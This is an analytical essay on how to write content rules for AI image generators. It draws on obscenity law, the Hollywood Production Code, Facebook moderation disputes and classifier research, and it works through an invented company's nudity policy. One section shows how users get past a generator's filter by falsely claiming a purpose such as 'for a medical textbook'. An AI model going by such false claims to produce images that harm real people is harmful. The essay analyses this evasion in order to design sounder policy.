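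The parts are different kinds of rule. Part (a) is a standard that depends on local opinion, and part (c) works as an exception. Part (b) is partly a list, because a state has to write down the conduct it means. The Court gave "a few plain examples" of what a state could write, such as patently offensive depictions of sexual acts, "actual or simulated", and lewd exhibition of the genitals.

Those examples soon became important in a case about *Carnal Knowledge*, a Hollywood drama that many critics had listed among the ten best films of 1971. Police in Albany, Georgia, seized a print in January 1972, after the film had already played in 29 Georgia towns. A jury convicted the cinema's manager, and the court fined him $750 and gave him twelve months' probation. The trial took place more than a year before *Miller*, so the jury applied Georgia's older definition of obscenity. Georgia's highest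 court upheld the verdict just after the *Miller* decision, and seemed to treat the jury's view of the film as almost conclusive.

In *Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court justices watched the film and reversed the conviction under the new test. They noted that the audience understands when characters are having sex, but the camera does not focus on the actors' bodies at those moments and never shows their genitals. The film had some nudity, but the Court wrote that "nudity alone is not enough" to make it obscene. Nothing in the film resembled the examples in *Miller*. The Court added that it could not uphold a conviction for depicting a woman with a bare midriff, even if a properly instructed jury had been unanimous.

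Twelve jurors watched a respectable film and found it obscene. The justices were able to clear the manager under the new test because it included facts that others could check, such as where the camera was pointing. If part (b) had ended at "patently offensive", the justices would have had only their own opinion to set against the jury's.

Justice William Brennan, who had written the Court's earlier definitions, agreed that the manager should go free but pointed out that the justices had again had to watch a film to decide whether it was legal. He thought the Court was still stuck in "the mire of case-by-case determinations of obscenity". His criticism was fair, although the examples did shorten the argument.

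### The costs of rules and standards

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the Harvard law professor Kaplow (1992) distinguished rules from standards by when someone decides their content. The drafter of a rule decides it before anyone acts, while a judge or reviewer applying a standard decides it afterwards, for each case. Rules therefore tend to take more work to write, while standards take more work to apply and make it harder for people to know in advance how to comply.

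The number of decisions then matters a great deal. Let *D* be the extra time needed to draft a precise rule instead of a standard, and *s* the time the rule saves on each decision. The rule saves time overall after *D*/*s* decisions. If drafting takes 200 extra hours and each decision becomes three minutes quicker, the company breaks even at 4,000 decisions. The Supreme Court has decided fewer obscenity cases than that, so a loose standard may have been sensible for it. The PCA issued more than 4,000 opinions within its first year or so, and OpenAI's tools produce that many images within seconds.

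Even a precise rule forbids some harmless things and permits some harmful ones, because the fact it tests for never matches the harm exactly. A standard can in principle fit the harm perfectly, but only if the people applying it judge well, and the history of "sacrilegious" gives reason to doubt that they will.

Kaplow's later entry, *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), separates how detailed a law is from when someone supplies the detail. People often confuse the two. "No nudity" is a rule, but a crude one, while the Code's phrase "undue exposure" probably had a quite detailed meaning by the time the PCA had written thousands of opinions. A company that publishes only a vague sentence may likewise have hundreds of pages of precise internal guidance, so its reviewers work from a rule while its users see only a standard.

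A language model needs about as little computation to judge whether a picture is "indecent" as to check it for a nipple, so standards no longer take much more work to apply than specific rules. They are still hard for users to predict. Somebody who reads "nothing indecent" has to try a request to find out whether it is allowed, while a rule like "no bare nipples" makes the result clear in advance.

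### Graded scales and paired examples

A graded scale sorts pictures by severity instead of dividing them into allowed and forbidden. Adobe uses one for violence and gore in work that people publish on its services. The policy doesn't mention image generation, but it would be easy to adapt. Its three grades of gore are these:

| Grade | What Adobe includes |
|---|---|
| Mild | Minimal blood, with no dead bodies or gore |
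| Moderate | Large amounts of blood on bodies and clothing, excessive bodily fluids, surface-level wounds |
| Graphic | Extensive blood, wounds, viscera or mutilated body parts, excessive bodily fluids and dead bodies, with an element of realism |

Violence has a matching scale, on which cartoon fights are mild and detailed depictions of probably fatal attacks are graphic. Adobe excludes graphic gore from areas without visibility controls such as a mature-content wall. It also excludes moderate violence from those areas if moderate or graphic gore accompanies it. It never allows what it calls illegal or extreme violent content, which includes depictions of torture and material that glorifies violent acts.

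The grade definitions include some useful factual criteria, such as whether a wound goes below the surface. Other criteria depend on words of quantity, such as "excessive" bodily fluids, which appear in both the moderate and graphic definitions. Two reviewers could easily give the same battlefield image different grades.

A reviewer's mistake matters less on a graded scale than under an outright ban. A picture graded one step too high may end up behind a warning, whereas a ban would remove it. A scale also suits the nudity rule's stated aim of avoiding offence, because it gives the company an option between producing a picture for everyone and refusing it.

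Meta tried to use examples to show what its AI products could produce. In August 2025, Reuters reported on the company's internal standards, which listed acceptable answers beside unacceptable ones. For the prompt "kids fighting", the standards allowed a picture of a boy punching a girl in the face but not a realistic picture of one small girl impaling another. If a user asked for a topless picture of a famous singer, the system could respond with a picture of her holding an enormous fish.

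A pair of examples shows reviewers roughly where the line is much faster than a definition does, but reviewers have to guess the reason for it. A reviewer who has seen Meta's examples of a punch and an impaling still doesn't know what to do about a broken arm. Examples can also commit a company to more than it intended. Meta's pair amounts to a decision that generated pictures of children hitting each other in the face are acceptable.

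### How software reads a written rule

Companies can build a written rule into software in three main ways. The first and crudest is a list of forbidden words, which produces refusals like the one for the naked mole-rat. The second is a conventional classifier. People label thousands of pictures according to the rule, and engineers train a model to reproduce the labels. The finished model doesn't contain the rule's wording and, like Justice Stewart, sorts pictures without giving reasons. If the company changes a definition, it has to relabel pictures and retrain the model.

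In the third method, engineers put the policy into the prompt of a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input. The model receives the policy's definitions with the image and returns a category. In principle, the company can change the rule by editing a paragraph.

Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVision*, built a classifier of this kind from two fairly small open models, with about 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. Users can choose a label alone or one with a written explanation. The training data came from a collection of 400 million web images, filtered so that a picture was kept as an example of violence, for instance, only if four other models all classified it as meeting the written definition. They also assembled a harder test of 2,863 pictures, 2,213 of them AI-generated, and had all the pictures labelled by hand in fifteen categories.

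SafeVision labelled 92.0 per cent of pictures correctly on the first dataset and 91.3 per cent on the hand-labelled one. It beat GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, by 8.6 and 15.5 per cent respectively, and ran over sixteen times faster. These are good results for small models, and the speed would suit a generator that delivers pictures in seconds, but roughly one label in twelve was wrong. The scores measure how well the classifier sorts pictures into set categories, which is easier than following a newly rewritten rule.

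Xu and colleagues warn that a model trained with only one question and answer per picture tends to learn the labelling task too narrowly and stop following the policy text. They wrote six varied questions for each picture to prevent this. A company that edits its policy should therefore check that decisions change too, because a classifier may keep applying the old rule.

During training, the researchers gave GPT-4o the pictures that SafeVision had misclassified. Where the existing policy didn't cover the content, GPT-4o revised the policy, and the researchers used the new wording to clean the data for the next round. This is an efficient way to find gaps, but because a model drafts part of the rule, a company that used the method would want a person to compare each revision with the rule's purpose.

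The fifteen hand-labelled categories resemble those a film censor might use. "Sex Organ" and "Woman Breast" name things a reviewer can point to, while "Sexy", "Shocking" and "Grotesque" are standards. Splitting a vague idea such as "adult content" into narrower questions makes each one easier to answer and lets staff see which answer was wrong. The overall decision may not improve, though, because it depends on how the company combines the answers.

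Long lists of prohibitions tend to cause wrongful blocks. Suppose a company turned O'Connor's forty-three grounds into yes-or-no checks and blocked any picture that at least one check flagged. If each check wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless pictures, and the errors were independent, the system would block 1 − 0.99<sup>43</sup> of harmless pictures, or about 35 per cent. A test like *Miller*, in which every part must be met, tends instead to miss forbidden pictures. If each of three checks correctly recognised 95 per cent of them, the test would catch only 0.95<sup>3</sup>, or about 86 per cent. Real errors are not independent, so both tendencies would be weaker in practice than these figures suggest.

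### The nudity rule in four forms

The invented company now drafts its nudity rule four times:

- **List:** *The generator does not produce images that show bare genitals, bare buttocks, a bare female nipple or a sexual act.*
- **Standard:** *The generator does not produce indecent images of the body.*
- **Multi-part test:** *The generator refuses an image if (a) it shows genitals, buttocks or a female nipple, and (b) the pose, framing or request is sexual, and (c) it has no evident artistic, medical or educational purpose.*
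- **Graded scale:** *Mild images show underwear, swimwear or a nude artwork within a larger scene. Moderate images show a bare body in a non-sexual way. Graphic images show a sexual act or a bare body in a sexual pose. The generator produces mild images freely, moderate images only when the request calls for nudity, and graphic images never.*

Staff try each draft on six requests. The fifth is for a seductive portrait of an invented woman in lingerie. In the sixth, a user uploads a photograph of a colleague in a suit and asks the generator to show her in her underwear. The last column gives the answer that follows from the two aims in the purpose line, which are to protect real people and to spare users nudity they didn't ask for.

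| Request | List | Standard | Multi-part test | Graded scale | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum visitors beside a nude statue | Refuse | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| A mother breastfeeding | Depends on the angle | Reviewers disagree | Allow | Unclear | Allow |
| A breast self-examination diagram | Refuse | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| A life-drawing study | Refuse | Probably allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
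| A seductive portrait of an invented adult | Allow | Reviewers disagree | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| A colleague's photograph, edited to show her in underwear | Allow | Probably refuse | Allow | Allow | Refuse |

The list does worst. It blocks the statue, the diagram and the drawing, and whether it blocks the breastfeeding mother depends on where the baby's head is. Staff could add exceptions, but they would need many.

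The standard gives sensible answers when the people applying it have good judgment, and it is the only draft likely to stop the edited photograph. Whether it does depends on the stage at which the company applies it. A reviewer who sees the upload and the instruction would probably call the request indecent, but a check of the finished picture alone would show only an unremarkable image of a woman in underwear.

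The graded scale is hard to apply to breastfeeding, because it isn't obvious whether a request for a nursing mother "calls for nudity". The company can settle this with a pair of examples like Meta's. The generator covers the nipple when someone asks for a picture of a mother breastfeeding in a café, and shows it when a midwife asks for a diagram of how a baby should latch on.

The multi-part test matches the purpose on the first five requests but fails on the sixth, which could ruin someone's life. The photograph doesn't meet part (a) because the colleague is wearing underwear rather than naked, and the test prohibits an image only if it meets all three parts. Even if the colleague were naked, the test wouldn't reliably prohibit the image, because a user could ask for a neutral pose and call the result a figure study.

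Three of the four drafts miss the edited photograph for the same reason. They measure how much of a body the picture shows, and the injury to the colleague comes from what the user did to a picture of her. The company therefore takes that request out of the nudity scale altogether and writes a bright-line rule for it:

*The generator does not edit a picture of a real person so that the person appears to be wearing less.*

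A classifier can check this by comparing the upload with the result, and nobody has to decide whether the result is sexual. The rule will block some harmless requests, such as a man asking to see his own holiday photograph without the coat. The company accepts these refusals because it would rather annoy him than expose the colleague.

The company keeps the graded scale for everything else, since it fits the second half of the company's purpose better than the other drafts do. The scale also bans graphic images of invented adults. Neither half of the purpose requires this, so the company records that part of the ban as a commercial choice.

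## Writing exceptions for art, medicine, news and fiction

The invented company's graded scale lets the generator show a bare body when "the request calls for nudity", but nobody has decided which requests do. Requests from an art student or a midwife presumably do. The company needs a context exception, a clause that permits an otherwise forbidden image because of its purpose, setting or value. Studios, legislators and judges have tried several versions, which differ mainly in who has to show that an image deserves the exception and how much of the image's surroundings to consider.

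### Compensating moral value

Hollywood's exception let a film show wrongdoing if the story made up for it. The usual name for this, "compensating moral value", doesn't appear in the Production Code. Maltby, in *The Production Code and the Hays Office*, finds it in drafts that the industry didn't adopt. Irving Thalberg, head of production at MGM, proposed that studios make a special effort to include "compensating moral values" in borderline films. Jason Joy, who ran the office that preceded the Production Code Administration, similarly wanted studios to add scenes that upheld accepted standards if a theme showed characters in a dubious light. He thought the effect of the whole film should count for more than single incidents.

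The adopted text was stricter. The Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America's *A Code to Govern the Making of Motion and Talking Pictures* (1934) accepted that stories often need evil in them. But it warned that punishment late in a film couldn't excuse a sin that had looked alluring, because the audience might forget the punishment and remember "only the apparent joy of the sin".

In practice the studios and the office bargained. From September 1931 studios had to submit every script, so that each film would have "a moral argument" that Joy could put to state censors. In April 1933 his successor, James Wingate, told RKO that *Bed of Roses* needed "positive qualities of retribution and regeneration" to offset seeming to glorify an adventuress. Joseph Breen later made such offsets routine. Maltby describes how, under Breen, plots reliably punished the guilty or revealed that sympathetic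 characters had been innocent.

Studios soon learned how much punishment a film needed to get its sins approved. The heroine of *Safe in Hell* chose to die rather than lose her virtue, which kept a sordid film just within the letter of the Code. *Ann Vickers*, adapted from a Sinclair Lewis novel, won approval through plot changes that made its theme contradictory. A company that allowed violent pictures "if the picture condemns the violence" could expect users to add similar token condemnation, such as a policeman at the edge of the frame.

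Another excuse, the literary quality of the source, didn't last long. In December 1932 a jury of producers accepted it for *A Farewell to Arms*, the film of Hemingway's novel. Breen and his ally Martin Quigley, a Catholic publisher, thought the excuse was sophistry and resolved to end its use.

In 1939 the association added two narrower exceptions. Characters could say "damn" or "hell" if a historical scene, or a quotation from the Bible or a literary work, required it. Films could also show nudity among the "natives" of a foreign land if the film-maker had photographed it there, the film was exclusively about that land and its people, and neither the film nor its advertising emphasised the nudity. A reviewer could check most of these conditions without judging artistic merit. The nudity exception was also plainly unfair. The Code's drafters had argued that nudity affects any normal viewer,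 so the exception makes sense only if foreigners' bodies are assumed not to have that effect.

### Redeeming value and serious value

Under the *Hicklin* test, a work's merit was no defence. One obscene passage could condemn a whole book, as *Do You Know It When You See It?* explains. American judges gradually relaxed this rule. In *United States v. Levine*, a federal appeals court held that a work was obscene only if its power to arouse outweighed its "literary, scientific or other merits".

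The Supreme Court went furthest in *Memoirs v. Massachusetts* (1966), a case about the eighteenth-century erotic novel better known as *Fanny Hill*. Under the leading opinion, which spoke for only three justices, a prosecutor had to show that a work was "utterly without redeeming social value". Almost any book has some value to somebody, so convictions became very hard to get. In *Miller* the Court called this "a burden virtually impossible to discharge" and required prosecutors to prove only that the work lacked serious value, so a trace of merit no longer saves the defendant. Justice Brennan objected that juries could now convict people over works that did have some value, without any measure of how much was "serious".

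His worry seems justified, because courts had trouble judging merit even under the more generous test. *I Am Curious (Yellow)*, a Swedish film from the 1960s, mixes sexual scenes with material on Marxism, civil protest and Franco's Spain. Courts found it obscene in about half of the jurisdictions where it played. Maryland's highest court thought the intellectual parts were "strained and contrived" and meant to get pornography past the censor. A federal appeals court cleared the film after hearing from film critics. Its judges asked only whether the film was an attempt to present ideas artistically, not whether it was any good. Judges can answer that question more consistently, but relying on it protects anyone who tries to look artistic.

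### The public-good defence

Under section 4 of Britain's *Obscene Publications Act 1959*, a court may not convict if the defence proves that publication is "justified as being for the public good" because it serves science, literature, art, learning or "other objects of general concern". Both sides may call experts on the work's merits.

*Obscene Publications*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, sets out the order of proof. The prosecution must first prove that the article tends to deprave and corrupt its likely audience, a question that juries normally decide without experts. If it succeeds, the defence must then prove that publication was for the public good. A publisher therefore argues that the book corrupts nobody and that, even if it does, publishing it serves the public good. Penguin Books called thirty-five witnesses in 1960 to defend *Lady Chatterley's Lover*.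 The jury acquitted, but English juries give no reasons, so nobody knows which argument persuaded them.

In 1977, Parliament narrowed the grounds for films to drama, opera, ballet and other arts, literature and learning, leaving out science and "other objects of general concern". A medical film would have to qualify as learning, and probably could. In *DPP v Jordan*, the House of Lords refused to let experts defend pornography by testifying that it was therapeutic for its users.

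| Design | What has to be shown | Who has to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Hollywood practice | The story makes up for the wrongdoing | The studio |
| *Memoirs*, 1966 | The work has no social value at all | The prosecutor |
| *Miller*, 1973 | The work has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value | The prosecutor |
| Obscene Publications Act 1959 | Publication serves the public good, even though the work tends to corrupt | The publisher |

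An image generator's default setting decides uncertain cases, as the burden of proof does in a trial when the evidence is evenly balanced. If a classifier puts the chance that a picture is medical at 50 per cent, a company that follows *Memoirs* produces the picture and a company that follows the British Act refuses it. Neither default is right for every rule. The company should probably produce the picture if the worst outcome is that a user sees a nude they asked for, but it should refuse if the picture might be of somebody's colleague.

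### "Taken as a whole" and the single picture

Under both *Memoirs* and *Miller*, courts judge a work "taken as a whole". It is obvious what the whole is for a novel, but a photograph might be complete in itself or part of an article or exhibition, and a court's choice between these can decide the case.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kois v. Wisconsin* (1972) concerned the underground newspaper *Kaleidoscope*. In May 1968 the paper ran a story about the arrest of one of its photographers for possessing obscene material. Two fairly small pictures of a nude man and woman embracing appeared beside the story, and the paper described them as similar to the ones the police had seized. Wisconsin convicted the publisher, John Kois, for those pictures and for a sex poem in a later issue. He received two consecutive one-year sentences and $2,000 in fines.

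The justices reversed both convictions. The pictures were "rationally related" to an article that the Constitution clearly protected, so the Court didn't need to decide whether Wisconsin could have banned them on their own. The poem appeared among ten others in the middle of the paper and had some marks of "an attempt at serious art", although the justices hinted that it wasn't a good one. But they wrote that a line of Voltaire on a flyleaf "will not constitutionally redeem an otherwise obscene publication". Context therefore counts only if the picture helps to make the point of the material around it, not if someone added that material just to excuse the picture.

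English law gives less protection to a picture in a magazine. If a publication consists of distinct items, the court considers each item as a whole, and one obscene item is enough to make the publication obscene.

American courts hadn't settled how any of this applied to an art exhibition in April 1990, when the Contemporary Arts Center in Cincinnati showed *The Perfect Moment*, a retrospective of Robert Mapplethorpe's photographs. Prosecutors brought charges over seven of the 175 pictures. Five showed sadomasochistic sex between men, and two showed children with their genitals visible. The center's director, Dennis Barrie, faced up to one year in jail. The center had restricted the exhibition to adults and given police officers a tour before it opened.

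Barrie's lawyers argued that the "whole" was the exhibition. In *City of Cincinnati v. Contemporary Arts Center*, Judge David Albanese of the Hamilton County Municipal Court ruled on 6 September 1990 that "the 'whole' is a single picture". He reasoned that a photograph stands alone within its frame and that people buy and sell it separately. The exhibition catalogue had left out the five sexual pictures, and the show's curator had said that it would probably have gone ahead without them. Albanese also noted that if the exhibition was a single work, five obscene pictures might make all 175 obscene.

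Albanese's main worry, the same one behind the Voltaire remark, was that if the exhibition were judged as a whole, a curator could protect any picture by hanging it among 168 respectable ones. This is a good argument against counting pictures, but it doesn't show that the setting is irrelevant. *Kois* weighed against his view, and he dismissed it on the ground that it was about sex poems and "pictures were not involved at all". He was mistaken, since the first conviction that the Supreme Court reversed in *Kois* was for the two photographs.

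The ruling allowed the jury to convict if it found just one photograph obscene, as the Los Angeles Times (1990) pointed out before the trial. Patrick Murphy, director of the Philadelphia institute that had organised the exhibition, told The Daily Pennsylvanian (*Gallery acquitted of obscenity charges*, 1990) that he had worried about jurors judging seven pictures apart from the rest.

The jurors relied on witnesses for context, because the exhibition had moved to Boston and they saw only photographs and video that the police had taken. H. Louis Sirkin, one of the defence lawyers, recalls in Getty's *Joe, N.Y.C. / Robert Mapplethorpe* that he had sent every expert to see the show in Cincinnati so that they could describe to the jury how the center had presented the pictures. The curator Janet Kardon testified about symmetry and the placing of a horizon line. The defence also argued that art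 doesn't have to be pretty. Frank Prouty, the prosecutor, told the jury that "the pictures speak for themselves" and called police officers to establish that the center had displayed them.

The eight jurors acquitted on 5 October after two hours or a little more, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jurors Clear Gallery, Director of Obscenity* (1990). Their first vote had been seven to one for acquittal on both charges. Some of them later told reporters that they disliked the pictures but accepted the experts' opinion that they were art. So the pictures passed one at a time, on the strength of evidence about where they came from and what the artist was doing. A classifier that receives only a finished image is working with roughly what Prouty offered the jury. (The two pictures of children, like Sally Mann's photographs of her own family, raise a separate problem, because artistic value doesn't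 help a child whom someone has harmed in making a picture.)

### Two disputes at Facebook

Social networks later had to apply exceptions to millions of pictures. In 2016 the Norwegian writer Tom Egeland posted a set of photographs on Facebook that had changed the history of war. The set included the 1972 news picture often called "Napalm Girl", which shows nine-year-old Kim Phuc running naked from a napalm attack in Vietnam. Facebook removed the picture under its nudity rules and suspended Egeland. When the newspaper *Aftenposten* and Norway's prime minister, Erna Solberg, posted it in protest, Facebook removed those posts too. The company first said it was hard to allow one photograph of a naked child and forbid others. After *Aftenposten*'s editor published a front-page open letter, Facebook allowed the picture, citing its historical importance.

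Facebook's first answer had some merit, because a reviewer with a few seconds per picture can't assess its place in history. But the company could solve this case without a general test by putting one famous photograph on a list of permitted images and having software recognise copies.

The second dispute began in October 2020, when a Brazilian user posted a breast cancer awareness image on Instagram, which Facebook owned. The image combined eight photographs of symptoms, five of them showing a woman's nipple. Facebook's written policy already allowed nipples for this purpose, but its software removed the post, apparently because it failed to detect the Portuguese words for "breast cancer" on the image. The Oversight Board, an outside panel that Facebook created to review its decisions, overturned the removal in January 2021 and recommended better detection of text in images.

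Facebook could have fixed the Norwegian case by rewriting its rule. The Brazilian case was a wrongful block under a rule that was already right, so rewriting the rule would not have helped. If a company writes an exception for educational diagrams but its output check looks only for nipples, the check will still block diagrams that show them.

### What a generator doesn't know

Most of the evidence that saved those works isn't available to an image generator. Kois's photographs ran beside an article, Mapplethorpe's were part of a museum-style retrospective and a larger body of work, and Penguin's novel had a famous author. The first decision about a generated image has to be based on the prompt, because the picture doesn't exist yet.

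Exceptions for news are the hardest to apply to image generators. The napalm photograph deserved protection because it recorded something that happened to a real girl. A generated picture of a similar scene isn't a record of anything, however realistic it looks, and may mislead people who take it for one. A company can sensibly let newspapers make maps and illustrations, but the usual justification for showing horrors in the news doesn't apply to invented ones.

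Users can state a purpose, but they can easily lie about it. Suppose a generator receives 1,000 requests for a bare body, 200 of them from people with a medical reason. At first, 150 of those 200 mention the reason, and 40 of the other 800 users falsely claim one. A medical claim is then true 150 times out of 190, or 79 per cent of the time, so it is decent evidence. Then somebody posts on a forum that the words "for a medical textbook" work. If 600 of the 800 start using them, a claim is true 150 times out of 750, or 20 per cent of the time. That is the same as the share of medical users among all the requests, so a user who makes the claim is no more likely than any other to have a medical reason.

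People can also share an image without the request that justified it. A user may honestly want a gory picture for a first-aid course, and a week later somebody else may send it to a classmate without mentioning the course. Hollywood didn't have quite this problem because a film, unlike a still picture, could include a later scene that compensated for the sin it showed.

These difficulties matter less if the rule exists only to prevent offence. Someone who pretends to be a midwife to see a diagram of breastfeeding has lied but hurt nobody, so the company has little reason to investigate him. False claims become dangerous when the picture could injure a third person. A company can therefore write loose exceptions to rules about offence, but should be much more reluctant to write any for rules that protect real people.

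### Four sources of context

**Evidence within the image.** A cutaway drawing with labelled organs looks like teaching material no matter who asked for it, even after someone forwards it. The output check can examine this evidence directly. But users can also ask for signs of seriousness, as in an explicit scene "in the style of an oil painting", which raises the same problem as the Voltaire quotation discussed earlier. Classifiers can also be too strict, and a 2024 audit found that they blocked genuine artistic nudes.

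The surrounding conversation can be evidence of why a user wants an image. A lecturer who has spent twenty minutes working on slides about examining patients has given better evidence of a medical purpose than a one-sentence claim would. Faking such a conversation takes some effort, though another chatbot could write the script. Conversation is probably more useful for refusing requests than for permitting them, because people who lie about their purpose almost always invent a good one. A user who mentions that the woman in the photograph is an ex-girlfriend should therefore be believed.

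An image generator could make exceptions for verified professional accounts. A hospital or an art school can prove what it is, and it has something to lose if its staff abuse the account. But verifying the user doesn't show what the picture is for. It also shuts out students and amateurs, and someone has to decide which institutions qualify. The Cincinnati judge decided that the Contemporary Arts Center was a gallery rather than a museum because it had no permanent collection. According to Getty, the center therefore lost a protection that museums had. A company that verifies "medical institutions" will face similar borderline cases, such as whether a tattoo-removal clinic qualifies.

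**Exceptions can be limited to named subjects**, regardless of who is asking. Adobe's policy on violence and gore partly takes this approach. Its educational exception covers anatomy diagrams, medical resources and public health announcements, which would work for a generator. Its fine art exception is harder to adapt because its examples are works in museums, textbooks and historical materials, and a newly generated image can't be in any of them. Lists of excepted subjects go out of date, as lists of prohibitions do, but users complain about the resulting refusals, so the company learns of the problem.

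The last of these seems the best starting point for a general-purpose generator. It requires no personal information, and users gain nothing by lying about their jobs. Details in the image can then confirm that it fits the exception. Verified accounts are worthwhile only for the few users who need something that would be dangerous in other people's hands.

### Ordinary fiction as part of the rule

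Fiction is too common to handle as an exception. In *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the moderation policies of 14 consumer AI tools and users' experiences. They drew on more than a thousand Reddit posts, according to the University of Chicago Department of Computer Science, where the team works. Users generally thought the tools blocked obviously malicious material well, but fiction writers complained that filters stopped violence in historical and fantasy stories. People who post on Reddit about moderation are more annoyed than the average user, so the posts show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

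In November 2026 Runway, which makes video generators, changed its written policy to explicitly allow sword fights, shootouts and horror scenes as long as the user isn't trying to cause real-world harm, according to gen-ai.news' *Closing the Gap Between Policy and Practice* (2026). Runway kept its limits on non-consensual scenarios, sexual material involving minors and graphic gore without context. It also gave users a way to report both wrongful blocks and content that should have been blocked.

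Runway's rule itself allows ordinary fictional violence, so directors don't need an exception for it. This suits how people make films. A director using a video generator makes one shot at a time, and a shot of a man falling off a horse with an arrow in him doesn't show the film's moral or plot, or even that it belongs to a story. If fictional violence needed an exception and each picture were judged alone, as the Cincinnati judge required, the director would have to justify every violent shot separately.

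People will still argue about the phrase "without context." A severed arm in a battle scene presumably has context, but it's unclear whether a close-up of the same arm does, even if the director plans to cut from one to the other.

### Exceptions to the nudity rule

For most of its cases, the invented company does what Runway did. It defines "calls for nudity" so that common, harmless requests fall inside the scale, and adds one real exception to the ban on graphic images. These rules cover only adult bodies.

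- *A request calls for nudity if it plainly asks for a nude, or if its subject is figure drawing, painting, sculpture, anatomy, medical examination, childbirth or how to breastfeed.*
- *The generator may show sexual anatomy or intercourse in a diagram or cutaway drawing, never in a photographic style.*
- *An image is graphic if a user could crop a graphic picture out of it.*
- *A user's stated profession or purpose does not change the result.*
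- *No exception applies to the rule against editing a picture of a real person so that the person appears to be wearing less.*

The clause about cropping determines whether an image is judged as a whole or by its parts. Without it, a user could ask for a gallery wall on which the largest painting is pornographic, and the scale would treat the result as a mild picture of an artwork in a larger scene. The company has in effect sided with Judge Albanese on graphic material, but it judges anything milder by the whole scene, because cropping a statue out of a museum picture doesn't make the statue more explicit.

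Staff run the six requests again, first as written and then with "for a medical textbook" added to each.

| Request | Result | Reason | With the added words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Museum visitors beside a nude statue | Allow | The subject includes sculpture | No change |
| A mother breastfeeding | Allow, with the nipple covered | An everyday scene doesn't call for nudity | No change, unless the user asks to see how the baby latches on |
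| A breast self-examination diagram | Allow | Medical examination is a named subject | No change |
| A life-drawing study | Allow | Figure drawing is a named subject | No change |
| A seductive portrait of an invented adult in lingerie | Allow | Underwear is mild on the scale | No change |
| A colleague's photograph, edited to show her in underwear | Refuse | The editing rule has no exceptions | No change |

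All six results now match the rule's purpose, and adding the magic words no longer changes them. The company must still make sure its software follows the new text, or it will repeat Facebook's mistake with the cancer poster. The output check needs the subject named in the request, because it may not otherwise be able to distinguish a bare breast in a diagram from one on a party invitation.

Staff then try a seventh request. A woman who is about to have breast reconstruction uploads her own photograph and asks to see how she might look afterwards. She has consented and has a good reason, but the generator refuses because a man with a stolen photograph of her could type the same words. This is one of the few cases where verified accounts might be worthwhile. A surgeon's clinic could hold the patient's written consent and make the image with her in the room. The company hasn't built that yet,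 so for now the generator refuses her request, which is unfair to her.

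## Deciding whose standards of offensiveness apply

The invented generator covers the nipple when someone asks for a picture of a mother breastfeeding in a café. Staff chose this because a bare nipple might offend people, but they never decided which people. A user in Copenhagen may find the covering prudish, while a user somewhere more conservative may dislike the picture even with the nipple covered. Older codes usually measured offence by community standards, meaning what the average person in a given place or group accepts, but the company still has to choose the place or group.

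### One film code for a whole country

Between 1911 and 1922, Pennsylvania, Ohio, Kansas, Maryland, New York and Virginia passed film censorship laws, and at least a hundred cities eventually had their own censorship boards. Leaving out whatever any important board disliked was cheaper for a studio than cutting a separate version for each, which led to the 1927 list of subjects to avoid.

Stricter places' standards also limited what audiences in permissive places could see. Most states never had a film board, but their cinemas showed films that studios had already cut to suit the boards in Ohio and Pennsylvania. New York had no law against interracial marriage, but the Production Code kept interracial romance off screens there too.

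By the 1960s the industry's code could be stricter than a state censor. The PCA rejected Sidney Lumet's 1964 drama *The Pawnbroker*, partly because two actresses bared their breasts. New York's censors licensed it without the cuts the PCA wanted. The producers appealed to the trade association, which voted six to three to grant an exception if they shortened the scenes, and they made only minimal cuts.

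The single code didn't even free the studios from local censors. Local boards, such as Maryland's, which kept reviewing films until 1981, could still cut a film that the PCA had approved, but more permissive places had no way to restore what the PCA had removed.

### Local opinion in obscenity law

In *Miller*, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to require a national standard for obscenity and accepted the trial jury's use of California's standards. It reasoned that the country was too large and varied for one measure, and that people in Maine or Mississippi didn't have to accept what Las Vegas tolerated. It also recognised the danger that a national standard would keep material out of places where people accept it, as Hollywood's code had done.

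Local standards make it hard for a distributor to know what is legal. For example, a cinema manager was convicted for showing *Carnal Knowledge* after cinemas across Georgia had already screened it. Judges also don't have to tell jurors what area the community covers.

*Pope v. Illinois* (1987) limited the role of local opinion in obscenity trials. Attendants at two adult bookshops in Rockford, Illinois, were tried for selling obscene magazines to detectives. The trial judges told the juries to decide everything, including whether the magazines had any value, by the views of ordinary adults across the state. The US Supreme Court held that juries shouldn't judge value this way. A work's value doesn't depend on how many local people accept it, so a jury should ask whether a reasonable person would find serious value in it. The Court added that a work could pass this test even if only a minority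 thought it valuable. It sent the cases back to the state court to consider whether the mistake had affected the verdicts.

Justice Scalia joined the ruling but doubted that anyone could judge artistic value objectively, since accomplished people had found art in "the replication of a soup can". He thought the reasonable person would have to be replaced by a "man of tolerably good taste", which is hardly a standard. His objection is much weaker for medical value, because people who disagree about whether a soup can is art can still agree that a diagram is useful for teaching breastfeeding.

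After *Pope*, courts applied community standards to offensiveness but not to serious value. Publishers then moved online, where anything they publish reaches every community at once.

### Publishing everywhere at once

The Child Online Protection Act of 1998 made it a crime for commercial websites to leave material "harmful to minors" open to everyone, and used community standards to define such material. In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court held only that this reliance on community standards did not by itself make the law too broad, and the justices agreed on little else.

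Justice Thomas, in a part of his opinion that two colleagues joined, put the burden on publishers. Fordham IPLJ's *The Internet, Obscenity, and Community Standards* (2011) quotes his advice that a publisher who wants to face only certain communities' standards should choose "a medium that enables it to target the release of its material". Justices O'Connor and Breyer wanted a national standard for the internet. Breyer, whom the First Amendment Encyclopedia quotes, warned that local standards would give the most puritan community "a heckler's veto affecting the rest of the Nation". Justice Stevens, in dissent, thought that neither a local nor a national standard could work online. The courts eventually struck the law down, and the government lost its last appeal in January 2009, according to the Digital Media Law Project's *"I Know It When I See It." The View from Where?*

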